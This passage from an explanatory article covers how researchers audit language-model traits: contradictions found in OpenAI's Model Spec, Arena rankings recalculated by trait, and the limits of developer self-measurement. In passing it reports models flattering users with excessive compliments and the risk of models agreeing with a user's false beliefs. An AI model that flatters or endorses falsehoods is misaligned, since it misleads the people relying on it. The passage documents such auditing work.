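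Zhang and colleagues also used the disagreements to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Three AI judges from different companies checked answers by five OpenAI models against it. The majority of judges found a problem with all five answers on 1.1% of random requests from the collection, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models strongly disagreed. If models respond in very different ways and every response breaks a rule, the rules may contradict each other, and the researchers found such contradictions when they read examples. Some of these requests may also just be harder. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time on whether answers followed the document.

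### Who did the measuring

Several of the researchers behind the stress test worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Claude models also wrote about two-thirds of the requests, scored the answers and named the values that set each model apart. A judge from another company therefore needs to check the finding that Claude puts ethical responsibility first. The test of OpenAI's rules has less of this problem because it used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

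Findeis and Kaufmann carried out *Feedback Forensics* at universities. They published their annotations and the models' answers, so other researchers can recalculate the scores or try a different annotator. Movva and colleagues ran their experiments at the University of California, Berkeley. One co-author was at Meta, which had only an advisory role, according to the paper.

Developers also measure traits in their own models, as Anthropic did for excessive praise in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. An outside group could compare the two models' compliments on its own prompts to test whether the newer model also flatters less in ordinary use, though this could not confirm Anthropic's exact scores.

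### What an audit is useful for

A developer can audit preference data before training and a new model before release. An audit like the one of Gemini would have made the excessive compliments in 2.5 Pro easy to see, but it would be much worse at detecting a model that endorses false beliefs. All ten models scored between −0.02 and 0.01 for agreeing with a user who is wrong, probably because few of the 500 prompts contained a mistake. To test for this kind of agreement, a developer would need prompts in which the user is wrong.

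A leaderboard could publish a trait profile beside each model's rank, so readers could see whether a popular model was also unusually long-winded or flattering. It could also correct the votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's scores with the unsafe votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A corrected ranking no longer measures what voters prefer, so a leaderboard would have to show it alongside the original.

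A company choosing a chatbot would learn most by comparing chatbots on its own customers' questions, since traits depend on the prompts. It would also need to repeat the audit after an update. For example, a company that moved from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.1 Chat would have received much shorter answers with far less formatting, which might suit a help desk but not a tutoring service.

Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues report that a developer changed a release because of their results. The closest case is OpenAI's investigation of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, which worked much like a trait audit and led the company to change how it trained later models. But people had noticed the habit before OpenAI investigated it.
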